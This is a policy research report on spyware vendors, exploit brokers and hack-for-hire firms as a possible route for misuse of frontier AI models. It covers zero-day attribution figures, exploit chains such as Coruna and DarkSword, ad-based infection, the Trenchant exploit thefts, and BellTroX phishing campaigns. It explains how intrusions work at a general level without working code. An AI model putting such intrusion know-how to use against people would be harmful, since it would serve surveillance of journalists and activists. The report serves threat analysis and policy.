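# Commercial hacking and spyware firms as a channel for misuse of frontier AI models

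## What are commercial intrusion firms, and why might AI misuse run through them?

Commercial intrusion firms are private companies that sell hacking, or the tools for it, to governments and private clients. Diplomats call what they sell "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that covers spyware, software flaws, hackers for hire and related services. The trade is large and mostly hidden. Panagiotopoulos (2026), a fellow at Tech Policy Press, cites a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought from it. An earlier figure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported in Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*, was at least 80 countries, but it covered only spyware, so the difference between the two figures is poor evidence of growth.

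AI models can now write software, search it for flaws and carry out parts of an attack. Commercial intrusion firms could plausibly do the most harm with these abilities, since they already have trained staff, paying customers and a list of targets. If so, AI companies and governments can start with them when trying to prevent misuse. Regulators can act against a firm's directors, its bank accounts and often its export licence. But rules for firms will leave most of the problem unsolved if it lies with intelligence services, criminal gangs and individuals, whom no licensing scheme reaches.

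### An ordinary sale

A police or intelligence agency may want to read the messages on one person's phone, but many states have nobody on staff who could break into a current handset. Chatham House (2024), the London policy institute, describes buying the capability as their alternative to building and maintaining it in-house. The agency therefore goes to a vendor. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), as reported by the news site The Record, describes the product as a bundle of the means of getting past the phone's defences, the spyware itself and the infrastructure behind it. The study also reproduced the terms of an offer from the vendor Intellexa, which by Candid.Technology's account asked €8 million for a remote "one-click" attack that installs spyware on phones. A one-click attack requires the target to tap a link once, while a zero-click attack needs nothing from the target and costs considerably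 more.

PCrisk's *Commercial Surveillance Companies Drive Zero-Day Development And Exploitation*, which summarizes Google's findings, notes that the agency, not the vendor, picks the target. Once the target taps the link, the agency starts receiving their passwords, text messages and email.

The spyware got onto the phone through an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to do what the software's maker did not intend. The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch for it is public. Once the maker issues a patch, the exploit works only on devices that have not been updated, so there are fewer potential victims. One exploit is rarely enough, because a phone's software has layers and an attacker who gets through one usually meets another. Vendors therefore assemble an exploit chain, a series of exploits that together give full control of the device.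 In many of the mobile attacks that Google examined in 2025, the attackers chained three or more flaws to reach a single goal, according to SecurityWeek. A patch for any one of those flaws can break the chain, so vendors have to keep finding replacements. This is the main reason to expect them to be interested in AI that finds flaws.

Some vendors write the whole chain themselves, while others buy parts of it. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study of middlemen for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites people with experience in the trade who said that each broker who resells an exploit adds 10 to 15 percent to the price. An exploit that its finder sells for $1 million would then cost the vendor between $1.33 million and $1.52 million after passing through three brokers. These figures are anecdotal, but resellers also mark up finished products.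 A reseller of Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli vendor NSO Group, added nearly $1.5 million to the price that Poland's anticorruption bureau paid.

### Four kinds of firm

The company in that sale is a spyware vendor, a firm that sells software, mostly to governments, for secretly taking over phones or computers. Google calls such firms commercial surveillance vendors. Jen Roberts, first author of *Mythical Beasts*, told Lawfare that spyware is software that gives unauthorised remote access to a device for surveillance or data extraction.

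A hack-for-hire firm carries out break-ins for paying clients instead of selling them software. It usually targets email and online accounts, and hands over what it finds. Exploit brokers, such as the Russian firm Operation Zero, are further up the supply chain. They buy working attacks from the people who found them and resell them, typically as single components. Surveillance contractors build or run monitoring for a state agency without necessarily breaking into anything, for example by sorting large volumes of social media posts into files on individuals.

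These businesses would want different things from an AI model. The hard part of a vendor's work is exploit engineering. A hack-for-hire firm needs background on its targets and messages those targets will believe, while a contractor has more text than its analysts can read. If models improve at one of these tasks, a firm that depends on another gains little, so a finding about "the industry" may hold for only part of it.

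Some firms fit more than one type. The Italian company RCS Lab was reselling another vendor's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan as early as 2012. A decade later, Roberts and colleagues note, security researchers identified it as the maker of its own product. Intellexa owns many of its middlemen outright. Anthropic caught S2T building a platform to profile social media users in 2026, which makes it look like a surveillance contractor, but a leaked brochure also described phishing and breaking into devices.

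The blurring also makes it harder to tell who did what. When Bangladesh bought surveillance technology in 2021, an Intellexa reseller sold it to a Swiss-run broker in the British Virgin Islands, which sold it on. Mexican resellers of Pegasus wrote contracts vague enough to conceal both the product and its maker. A researcher or broker early in such a chain could use AI to find a software flaw, and the vendor whose name is on the spyware might never have had an account with an AI company.

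### Reasons for suspicion and reasons for doubt

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that runs it, the provider, can see and ban the accounts that use it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot block a user's access.

Uplift is what an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of abuse of the company's Claude models, uses the word for both a boost in capability and the extra harm that follows, and looks for both in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A boost in capability doesn't always cause extra harm. A vendor might finish its work in half the time but harm no more people, because its client wanted only ten phones hacked. Uplift is also hard for a provider to measure, since its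 records cover what an account did with the model but not what the same people would have managed without it.

One reason to suspect that AI misuse might run through commercial intrusion firms is that their staff are skilled. *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* describes an industry whose developers in many cases came from the intelligence services of US allies. People with that training can tell which of the flaws a model finds are real and know how to use them. The firms also already have customers. A lone hacker with a powerful model still has to find a victim and a way to make money from the break-in, whereas a vendor has a contract with a client who names the target.

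Legal cover is another reason AI misuse might run through these firms. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a voluntary text from a diplomatic initiative led by Britain and France, recognises that many intrusion tools have legitimate purposes, such as national security, the investigation of serious crime and the testing of an organisation's own defences. A firm that serves those purposes can hire openly, rent servers and give an AI provider a respectable, and possibly true, reason for its questions.

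Zero-days are rare and expensive because few people can find them, which has limited how many vendors can compete and how much they can sell. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* argues that AI removes much of this limit. Mid-tier vendors could then produce what only the leading ones could before, newcomers would need less capital, and sanctions would be less effective because firms would have smaller costs to recover. Vendors do use many zero-days: Google tied 18 of the 42 it could attribute in 2025 to them, definitely or probably, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). However, the Atlantic Council piece is a forecast based on incentives, and it names no vendor that had found an exploit with AI.

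There is also a case against expecting AI misuse to run through these firms. NSO Group reportedly held several zero-days at once and moved from one to the next as patches arrived. A firm like that already has what the model offers, so it would mainly save money. If exploits become cheap enough, some governments may make their own tools and stop buying. In January 2024, the UK NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* put companies that sell to states in a middle group, with capable states and organised crime, and expected "minimal uplift" for that group in malware and exploits over two years. It expected more uplift for novices, including less-skilled hackers for hire, though from a low base. The forecast period has ended and models have improved enormously since, but better models alone don't refute the reasoning that AI adds least where skill is already high.

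Better models may weaken the case for singling out these firms. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced state operations and individuals, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If anyone can get near-expert help from a model, the firms' expertise sets them apart less, though their clients, targets and legal cover would still distinguish them.

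Commercial intrusion firms also have a legal business to lose, unlike ransomware gangs, which are illegal from the outset. The Atlantic Council's September 2025 market survey reports that a US court imposed $168 million in punitive damages on NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp's infrastructure. It is less clear how much this risk restrains vendors, because many belong to complicated corporate networks that make them hard to trace.

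The case for suspecting these firms is stronger on what they had before AI than on what AI changes for them. People can accept nearly all of the arguments for and against suspicion and still disagree about where a safeguard should go.

### Six tests and three rivals

To call an actor well placed to misuse AI is to make several claims at once, and six tests separate them.

1. Ability to turn model output into a working operation. A piece of attack code is not an intrusion. Somebody has to test it against real devices, run the servers, and notice when it fails.
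2. Demand and targets. Does the actor have someone who wants the break-in and will pay for it, or a strong motive of its own?
3. Access to capable models, whether through a provider that may ban the account or through open-weight models that may be less capable.
4. Gain over what the actor could already do. This is uplift, and the comparison is always with the same actor without AI, never with a beginner.
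5. Reach of the resulting harm, which means how many people it touches and how badly. Spyware on one journalist's phone and the theft of a million customer records both count, and no common unit exists for them.
6. Exposure to law and bans. An actor that courts, sanctions or a provider can hurt has reasons for restraint that others lack.

The same trait can count for a firm on one test and against it on another. Skill helps a firm use a model's output but also reduces how much it gains from having the model. A client list supplies demand but may keep the number of victims small. A firm could therefore rank above a cruder actor on several tests and still add less harm.

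State services, criminal groups and lone operators could also misuse AI for hacking, and the first two currently do more harm than commercial intrusion firms. Daily Maverick (2026) reported a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that his agency handles about four nationally significant incidents a week. He said that most of the gravest now originate "directly or indirectly" with nation states, while criminal threats such as ransomware remain the most common risk to organisations. Lone operators, from activists to freelance thieves, matter mainly because of how much AI might increase their capabilities.

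As Horne's "indirectly" suggests, any such ranking is difficult because a state service and a commercial firm can both take part in one intrusion, with the government choosing the target and the company making the intrusion possible. In a fair comparison, the company gets credit only for what its client could not have done alone. That may be close to nothing when the client is a government like that of the United States, whose own capabilities Scott-Railton thinks the spyware industry probably cannot match. For many other buyers, it could be almost the whole operation.

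## What do spyware vendors sell, and how much known hacking is theirs?

Along with the spyware, a vendor sells a console that the customer's officers use to direct it. The vendor also has to include repairs, because the spyware may stop working whenever Apple or Google patches a flaw it depends on.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes spyware from the Turkish vendor PARS Defense. An operator could retrieve a list of accounts and apps from an infected iPhone, thumbnails of photos from a chosen period, or the contents of an app's database. The spyware also had commands to record sound and report the phone's location, but the copies Google collected lacked the code to carry them out. Google suspects the operator's server sends that code later.

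Google also saw attackers receive updates. In November 2025, a group attacking iPhone users in Saudi Arabia started with exploits for one version of iOS. Several days later it had an exploit for a newer version, and by the end of the month it had one for a version released in September. A government that buys spyware depends on whoever maintains it, because without updates it loses access to every target who keeps their phone current.

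Attackers need exploit chains because a phone's software is divided into compartments. The code in a web page runs in a compartment that can reach almost nothing else on the phone, so an attacker who takes over that compartment still can't read a message. DarkSword, the exploit chain that PARS Defense and others used, went from there to a second compartment with more access, then to a system service, and finally to the core of the operating system. It had exploits for six flaws but needed only five on any one phone, because two of the exploits did the same job on different versions of the software.

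*Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), describes an attack on Samsung phones that used a single flaw in image-reading software. The attackers got every photo and video on the phone, which would be enough for many surveillance customers, though they did not get control of the whole device.

Intellexa, the vendor whose €8 million offer Google published, has kept selling under sanctions. The US Treasury sanctioned its founder and several of its companies in 2024. According to Charrier and colleagues, by late 2025 Intellexa had adapted its operations and tools and was still delivering "extremely capable spyware to high paying customers". They describe it as a prolific buyer and user of zero-days, so it does not rely only on what its own engineers find. This may have helped it survive, since it is hard to cut off a vendor's supply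 of exploits when it can buy them from several sources.

Candiru, an Israeli vendor, has lasted even longer under restrictions. In 2021, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. An American company, Integrity Partners, invested in it anyway in early 2025.

### The market around the vendors

Nobody has a complete list of the companies in the spyware market. The most ambitious public attempt is from the Atlantic Council. In a September 2025 update, Roberts and colleagues listed 561 entities in 46 countries that had taken part in the market between 1992 and 2024. They included a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or civil society researchers reported that it sold spyware, or if court records or leaked documents showed that it did. They then searched corporate registries and other public records for its investors,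 suppliers, subsidiaries, holding companies and senior people.

The total includes individuals and investors as well as spyware vendors. Of the 130 entities new to this edition, 55 are individuals, 34 are investors and four are vendors. The rise from the first edition's 435 entities in 42 countries came more from better searching than from growth. Of the new entries, 43 were founded in 2024, and the other 87 are older entities that the first edition had missed.

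When the researchers found no evidence either way about whether an entity was still active in 2024, they counted it as active. This raises the total, probably by keeping some dead companies on the list. But they found little or nothing in the registries of Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands, which lowers it. The gaps in Israel and India are especially important because those two countries, along with Italy, have the highest concentrations of known entities.

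The number of US-based investors rose from 11 to 31, which made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample. This is a count of investors, not money, so one large fund could outweigh many small ones. Still, some of the investments were in well-known vendors. In late 2024, for example, the American firm AE Industrial Partners invested in Paragon Solutions, an Israeli vendor whose spyware the Italian government used on human rights defenders.

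Middlemen are the hardest part of the market to document. The first edition identified two resellers worldwide, and the second found ten in Mexico alone, largely because leaks and a Mexican government transparency effort had exposed them. Other countries may have just as many undiscovered resellers.

For their 2026 study of these middlemen, Roberts and colleagues conducted anonymous interviews in autumn 2025 with senior staff at offensive hacking companies in the United States and Europe, security researchers, and some of the middlemen themselves. The middlemen they interviewed had served buyers in Europe and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), so their accounts may be a poor guide to how brokers in Moscow or the Gulf do business.

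The study distinguishes brokers from resellers, who obtain the rights to a finished product and sell it under their own arrangements. A reseller may rebrand the product, adapt it to local conditions, train the customer's staff and provide technical support. A reseller can therefore give a customer with few skilled staff some of the expertise it needs to run the operation.

Middlemen also supply missing parts of exploit chains, which helps vendors make products they could not easily develop alone. They find buyers in places vendors can't easily reach. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, notes that middlemen have arranged deals that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented.

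Roberts and colleagues found that middlemen raise prices and also reduce the variety of products on sale. If several vendors get a component from the same broker, their supposedly separate products can depend on the same flaw, which buyers might not notice. A single patch could then break all of them.

### Infection through advertisements

A vendor also has to get its exploit to the right device without alerting the target, and at least one company made a business of doing this.

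When someone opens a web page or app that shows advertisements, an automated auction often decides which one they see. Bidders receive information about the person and the device to help them decide what to offer. The Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware, reports in *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) that the Israeli company Discover-Tech turned this system into a service for spyware firms. Its platform let them profile and identify large numbers of people, then send an infected advertisement to the individuals they wanted to hack. The attack began when the advertisement loaded, without the target having to click on anything.

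The Citizen Lab has high confidence that attackers used this method to infect Al Jazeera devices with Candiru's spyware. The attackers targeted at least 45 of the network's devices in 2024 and 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026), though this is not the number they infected. The Citizen Lab's full study, *Exposing AdFection* (2026), is the first public confirmation that surveillance firms use advertisements this way, though they might have been doing so for some time.

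Far more people were tracked through Discover-Tech's advertisements than were hacked. The advertisements reached more than 120,000 websites and 75,000 apps, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters in *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say*. Confiant, an advertising security company that investigated Discover-Tech separately, estimated that Discover-Tech put out at least 10 million advertisements a day. Confiant could tie only a tiny fraction of them to Candiru. Counting everyone whose movements and habits the service recorded would give a vastly larger estimate of how many people it harmed than counting infected devices.

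*Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had listed Discover-Tech as an approved vendor since 2020 and dropped it only after the attack on Al Jazeera became public. In four months, the company bid for 3.77 billion advertising slots, about 31 million a day, yet the Citizen Lab found no evidence that it did any legitimate advertising. If an intrusion firm can pass for an advertiser on that scale for years, other companies that check their customers, including AI providers, may also find such firms difficult to recognise.

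Its backers came from the surveillance business. Eric Banoun, who sat on its board from 2020 to 2025, had co-founded two surveillance firms with close ties to NSO Group and Intellexa. Its shareholders included a company linked to Sara Hamou, who managed Intellexa's corporate network. A Greek court has sentenced Hamou to eight years in prison over a spyware scandal there, and an appeal is pending.

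Satter reports that Discover-Tech served other Israeli surveillance firms besides Candiru. Any improvement to its platform could therefore have helped several vendors and their government customers.

### How much of the hacking is theirs?

The closest public measure is Google's yearly count of zero-days. Google found 90 that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. It identified at least a probable culprit for 42 of the 90.

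Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports 15 zero-days firmly attributed to spyware vendors, 12 to states and 9 to criminals. The Record also counts probable cases, which raises the vendors' total to 18 and the states' to 15. The criminal total stays at 9 because Google's figure for criminals already includes confirmed and likely cases.

| Attributed to | Zero-days | Share of the 42 attributed | Share of all 90 |
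|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% | 20% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% | 17% |
| Financially motivated criminals | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| No known user | 48 | – | 53% |

It was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Headlines about vendors overtaking states are accurate for the 42 cases, but the lead is only three. If the three probable vendor cases belonged to neither group and the three probable state cases were confirmed, each group would have 15.

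The 48 unattributed zero-days matter more. States would move ahead of vendors if they had used just four more of these than vendors had. For example, if states used 26 and vendors 22, the totals would be 41 and 40. Even if all 18 vendor attributions are right, vendors' share of the 90 could be anywhere from 20%, if they used none of the 48, to 73%, if they used all of them. Vendors would account for about 39 of the 90 if the 48 divided in the same way as the 42, but the cases that investigators can attribute are probably not typical of the ones they can't.

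Google can also count only the zero-days that somebody has detected and disclosed, and attacks on some products are easier to detect than others. Vendors mostly attack phones and browsers. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to states were in security appliances and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet. Most edge devices cannot run the monitoring software that defenders use on ordinary computers. Google found 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and thinks the real number was higher, an undercount that would tend to hide the work of states.

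Charrier and colleagues say that spyware vendors have become more careful about concealing their operations, which probably hinders discovery. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, and Google attributes the decline partly to stronger browsers and partly to attackers who are harder to observe. The published figures don't show whether the count misses more attacks by vendors or by states.

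Exploit chains also make zero-day counts harder to interpret, because an attack on a single phone can use three or more zero-days, each of which can count toward a vendor's total. The number of zero-days found in phone operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because researchers recovered more complete chains, where in earlier years they had sometimes found only a piece.

Criminals, however, can attack many organisations with one or two flaws. In 2025 a group using the name of the Clop extortion gang exploited flaws in Oracle's business software and sent extortion emails to hundreds of organisations. That campaign added two zero-days to the count, fewer than the three a vendor would have added if its customer had hacked a single journalist with a three-part chain. Zero-day counts are a reasonable measure of who has access to rare exploits, but a bad measure of how many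 people or organisations an attacker has harmed.

The comparison between vendors and states is also somewhat artificial, because Google's category counts vendors and their customers together. Clement Lecigne, an engineer on the Google team, told The Record that most of the vendors it tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". Vendors and state groups together account for 33 of the 42 attributed cases, or 79%, and in most of those a government was probably the one spying. The change in 2025 was in how many of the exploits Google traced had come through a commercial supplier.

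### Coruna

Google's count leaves out attacks on flaws that already have a patch. Such attacks can still reach many people, as a set of iPhone exploits called Coruna did in 2025.

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits, in five complete chains, for iPhones running software that Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it to three users in 2025. In February, Google caught parts of the kit in an attack by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. In the summer, it found the same exploits on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using them against selected visitors from a particular area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake financial websites, where they targeted iPhone users in any location to steal their cryptocurrency.

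iVerify, a mobile security company, called it the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS exploit kit uses 23 exploits* (2026). By then the kit was useless against an up-to-date phone. A vendor whose customers want to hack a few well-protected people might consider such an exploit spent, but thieves can make money from the many people who haven't updated.

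Coruna's origin is less certain than its route. iVerify found similarities between it and earlier tools from developers affiliated with the US government, and Google noticed that Coruna's developers had documented the exploits in native English. Both findings fit an American or allied developer, but neither proves it, since developers change employers and code gets copied. Two of the exploits use flaws also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. This is weaker evidence, because two teams can write separate exploits for the same flaw.

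The kit's three users are well established, but it is unclear who wrote it, who sold it or how it changed hands. iVerify describes a spread from commercial vendors to states and then to criminals, which matches the order in which Google saw the three users. But they may not have acquired it in that order. All three could have bought from one broker, or the Russian group could have had Coruna long before Google noticed. Google only suggests that there is an active market in second-hand zero-day exploits.

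Some comments in the cryptocurrency-stealing program in the criminals' version read as if a language model might have written them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. If so, the criminals used AI for fairly ordinary programming and got the exploits, which were the difficult part, from somebody else.

### DarkSword

DarkSword spread while some of the flaws it exploited were still zero-days. Google identified at least four operations that used it between November 2025 and March 2026. One group, in Saudi Arabia, lured people to a fake Snapchat page in November. PARS Defense's spyware appeared in Turkey later that month, and a different customer used it in Malaysia in January. By December, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was also using DarkSword to attack visitors to Ukrainian websites.

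Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks other vendors or attackers probably have DarkSword too. Google's account links Coruna, but not DarkSword, to an identified criminal group. One of the programs installed with DarkSword could steal cryptocurrency data, but its user was the suspected Russian espionage group.

Google concludes that all of these users started from the same code and altered it for their own needs. It does not name the developers or say how each user got a copy. PARS Defense is known to have used DarkSword, but not to have written it.

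The alterations give some indication of their makers' skill. PARS Defense encrypted its exploits on their way to the phone and, in its early attacks, correctly matched the exploit to the phone's software. The version used by the group in Saudi Arabia had errors in the part that chose the exploit. The suspected Russian group left a comment in Russian suggesting that it did not know whether one step was still necessary. Although its campaign ran later, it also could not attack the newest version of Apple's software that the others could.

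These attackers could run an exploit chain that they may not have fully understood or been able to write. Copying an exploit lowers the skill needed to use it in an operation, at least when its developers have done most of the technical work. Copied exploits, like AI, therefore make an attack's sophistication a poor guide to who is behind it.

### The Trenchant thefts

Investigators know much more about how exploits got out of Trenchant, because the seller confessed. Trenchant is the division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. The seller was its general manager, Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) traces his career from the agency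 to one of the two companies that L3Harris later combined into Trenchant.

Williams stole exploits from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero, the Russian exploit broker. CyberScoop reports that Williams took at least eight exploits or parts of exploits. The broker promised Williams millions of dollars for them. Operation Zero says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered Williams to serve 87 months in prison and forfeit $1.3 million and other assets, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The US Treasury sanctioned the broker the same month.

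Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how serious the leak was. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* quotes the prosecution's view that the tools could have let a buyer "potentially access millions of computers and devices around the world". Williams's lawyer replied that they were "commercial products", not classified government tools. These claims can both be true, and the lawyer's is hardly reassuring, since it means a private company held such tools as ordinary stock. But the prosecution was arguing for a longer sentence, and it described what the tools might do rather than attacks traced to them. Trenchant's estimated loss of $35 million doesn't measure harm to victims either.

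ClearanceJobs' *U.S. defense contractor faces 87 months in prison for selling secrets* (2026) points out that the public still doesn't know which tools Williams sold, or whether Operation Zero knew who Williams was. Google's account of Coruna doesn't connect it to the Williams case. Coruna's suspected American origin, the Russian buyer in the Williams case and the rough match in timing are not enough to establish a connection.

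Trenchant sold its tools only to the United States and allied governments, which is about as careful as sellers in this industry get. The tools still reached a broker that supplies Russia, because the person who ran the business took them, not because a customer leaked them. Rules about whom a firm may sell to would not have prevented this, though tighter internal security might have.

### Why one exploit can serve many users

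An exploit is information, so a seller who hands over a copy still has the original. Finding the flaw and making the exploit reliable may take a skilled team months, but supplying it to a second customer takes far less work. Until the software's maker fixes the flaw, several customers can use the same exploit.

The owner therefore has a commercial reason to sell the same work repeatedly. A vendor can license it to several governments, and a broker can sell it to several vendors. Employees and customers can also pass it on without permission, which adds to the harm but earns the vendor nothing.

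Hacking groups other than vendors also share exploits. Google believes that Chinese espionage groups increasingly develop exploits and share them with one another. In July 2025, a criminal group exploited a flaw in the file compression program WinRAR before a patch existed, and at least one other group used the same flaw during the same period. But the Chinese groups appear to share with others working for the same state, whereas a vendor supplies customers who may have no connection with one another, including governments that could never have developed the exploit.

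This affects how to measure any help that AI gives to the firms. Suppose a model saves an exploit developer three months of work, and the resulting exploit chain goes to two vendors with five government customers each. Ten agencies then have a capability that they would otherwise have got later or not at all. A study that measured only the developer's time savings would miss most of this effect. The effect would be much smaller if the vendors already had another working chain, because the customers would only be getting a spare.

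Sharing an exploit makes it less secure for those who depend on it, because each new user gives defenders another chance to find it. In February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using Coruna, Google could recover only parts of one exploit chain. It recovered all five chains after the criminals had spread the kit across their fake websites, in one case using a version that left the exploits readable and included the developers' internal names for them. A vendor with a valuable zero-day therefore has good reason to keep it away from such users, and some vendors may limit their sales to do so.

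Once an exploit has spread to other groups, however, a patch removes only part of its value. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups have learned advanced techniques from Coruna that they can adapt to newly discovered flaws. They no longer need the original developer for those techniques, but they still need new flaws, which AI could help them find.

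## How do hack-for-hire firms work, and what have platform takedowns shown?

A hack-for-hire firm seldom needs a new software flaw, because it can usually get into an email account with the owner's password. Its staff send the owner a deceptive message with a link to a copy of a familiar login page, a trick called phishing. If the owner types a password into the copy, the hackers use it to log in and read the mail. Patching software flaws doesn't prevent phishing, because it works by deceiving the owner.

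The customer doesn't need technical staff either, since the firm does the hacking, so private companies and individuals can buy an intrusion as easily as a government can. In 2023 the NCSC reported growing use of hackers for hire "to gain the upper hand in business dealings or legal disputes", according to Insurance Journal (2023). Its French counterpart, ANSSI, said that mercenary hackers were increasingly targeting the legal sector.

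Governments hire these firms too. Former employees and others told Reuters that by 2010 a division of Appin, an Indian company known for cybersecurity training, was hacking for both governments and companies (*How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles*, 2022). A lawyer for Appin's co-founder denied any wrongdoing.

Reuters also collected the best public figures on costs, from a Delhi firm called BellTroX. By 2016 BellTroX employed dozens of people, some of whom earned as little as 25,000 rupees a month, then about $370. A former executive, who left in 2013, said the firm could charge from a few thousand dollars per account to $20,000 for a "priority" target. A $20,000 fee would have covered the lowest salary for four and a half years. Reuters could not determine the firm's revenue, and nobody has published its accounts. But wages were probably its main cost, because it did not need to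 buy exploits, and websites and email accounts are cheap.

### BellTroX, from client to victim

Sumit Gupta worked at Appin before founding BellTroX, which he registered in May 2013. Early that year, he did a hacking job for people at ViSalus, an American distributor of diet shakes that was suing sellers who had left for a competitor. ViSalus's security director, Carlo Pacileo, had hired a private detective, Nathan Moser, on a retainer of $10,000 a month, and Moser knew Gupta. Gupta broke into the email of the competitor's executives and sent back screenshots and passwords.

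Aviram Azari, a former Israeli policeman, ran a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. Clients hired his intelligence firm to manage "projects", and he paid several hacking groups, including one in India, to do the phishing. The hackers sent him lists tracking their progress against each victim and told him whenever they got into an account. Clients paid him more than $4.8 million in just under five years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*). The prosecutors did not name the Indian group, but four people familiar with the case told Reuters that it was BellTroX.

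A detective who acts as an intermediary finds the hackers and distances the client from the crime. Hiring hackers through detectives seems to have been common. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry* (2022) describes alarm among Western corporate investigators when BellTroX was publicly exposed, because so many of them had used Indian companies to hack email.

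One of Azari's projects targeted climate campaigners in the United States. In January 2016 a group of them met in New York under the slogan #ExxonKnew to discuss how to hold Exxon Mobil accountable for climate change. About a month later one of them, Kert Davies, received an email that appeared to come from Facebook and read "Kert, you have 5 poke." Davies clicked on links in several such messages before he became suspicious (Beaumont, 2026, *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*).

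Other messages were much more convincing. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020), a study of the group behind them, describes emails in which the hackers posed as campaigners' colleagues and lawyers and mentioned confidential documents about Exxon. The hackers also targeted relatives, including at least one campaigner's young child. They knew who had informal authority over whom, which would have been hard to learn from public sources alone. The researchers concluded that someone had probably given the hackers detailed instructions about whom to approach and what each person might respond to.

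The phishing rose and fell with events in the dispute. In a sample of messages that the campaigners found in their inboxes, it stopped after March 2016, when a reporter started asking about the private meeting. It resumed in June 2017, when New York's attorney general accused Exxon of making potentially misleading statements, and increased again shortly before New York City sued the company in January 2018.

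The Citizen Lab linked Dark Basin to BellTroX with high confidence, partly because employees were careless. They tested their phishing links with their own CVs and posted about their techniques on social media, with screenshots that showed websites the group used.

### How many targets, and how many victims?

Dark Basin used link-shortening services that numbered their links in sequence, so the researchers could list the links by going through the numbers. They found 27,591 links to fake login pages. There were fewer targets than links, since some valuable targets received more than a hundred phishing attempts each, but the targets still included thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents.

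Reuters obtained a second set of records from two companies whose email services the hackers had used. It contained more than 80,000 messages sent to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020. Analysts at Google, LinkedIn and the security company Mandiant tied the messages to BellTroX, Appin and a third Indian firm, CyberRoot. The targets included about 1,000 lawyers at 108 law firms, and Reuters matched the hacking attempts to 35 legal cases.

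Neither set of records gives a success rate. SecurityWeek reported that investigators in the Azari case identified roughly 300 targets and confirmed that the hackers had got into the accounts of 100. That one-in-three rate is probably too high for the whole campaign, because investigators can identify people more easily when the hackers have left stolen data behind. Prosecutors put Azari's victims in the thousands.

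Even a successful break-in may not get the client what it wanted. BellTroX repeatedly tried to hack a lawyer who was defending Nigeria in a $1.5 billion arbitration over oil fields, and it also targeted more than 100 employees of the oil company involved. In June 2017 the arbitrators received an email in the lawyer's name with documents that seemed to wreck the government's case. The lawyer said hackers had stolen the documents and faked the email. The family suing Nigeria lost anyway in 2020, and the judgment barely mentioned the documents. The lawyer believes they are still the reason Nigeria recovered only $660,000 of its $3.8 million in legal expenses. Reuters could not confirm this or find out who had commissioned the hack, and a member of the family said he had nothing to do with it.

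According to Reuters, court records show that stolen documents shaped the verdicts in several other cases, and at least 11 groups of victims had their emails leaked or produced as evidence in the middle of a trial. Because one inbox can be enough to affect a case, the number of hacked accounts is about as poor a measure of harm here as the number of zero-days is for spyware.

### What the courts have established

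Pacileo and Moser pleaded guilty to computer crimes over the ViSalus hacking. American prosecutors also charged Gupta but never caught him. He told Reuters in 2020 that he had worked for private investigators but had "not done all these attacks". In Israel, a private detective admitted hiring Indian hackers during a dispute over the right to distribute Kia cars. A judge ordered the detective to compensate a Korean businessman and destroy the stolen data.

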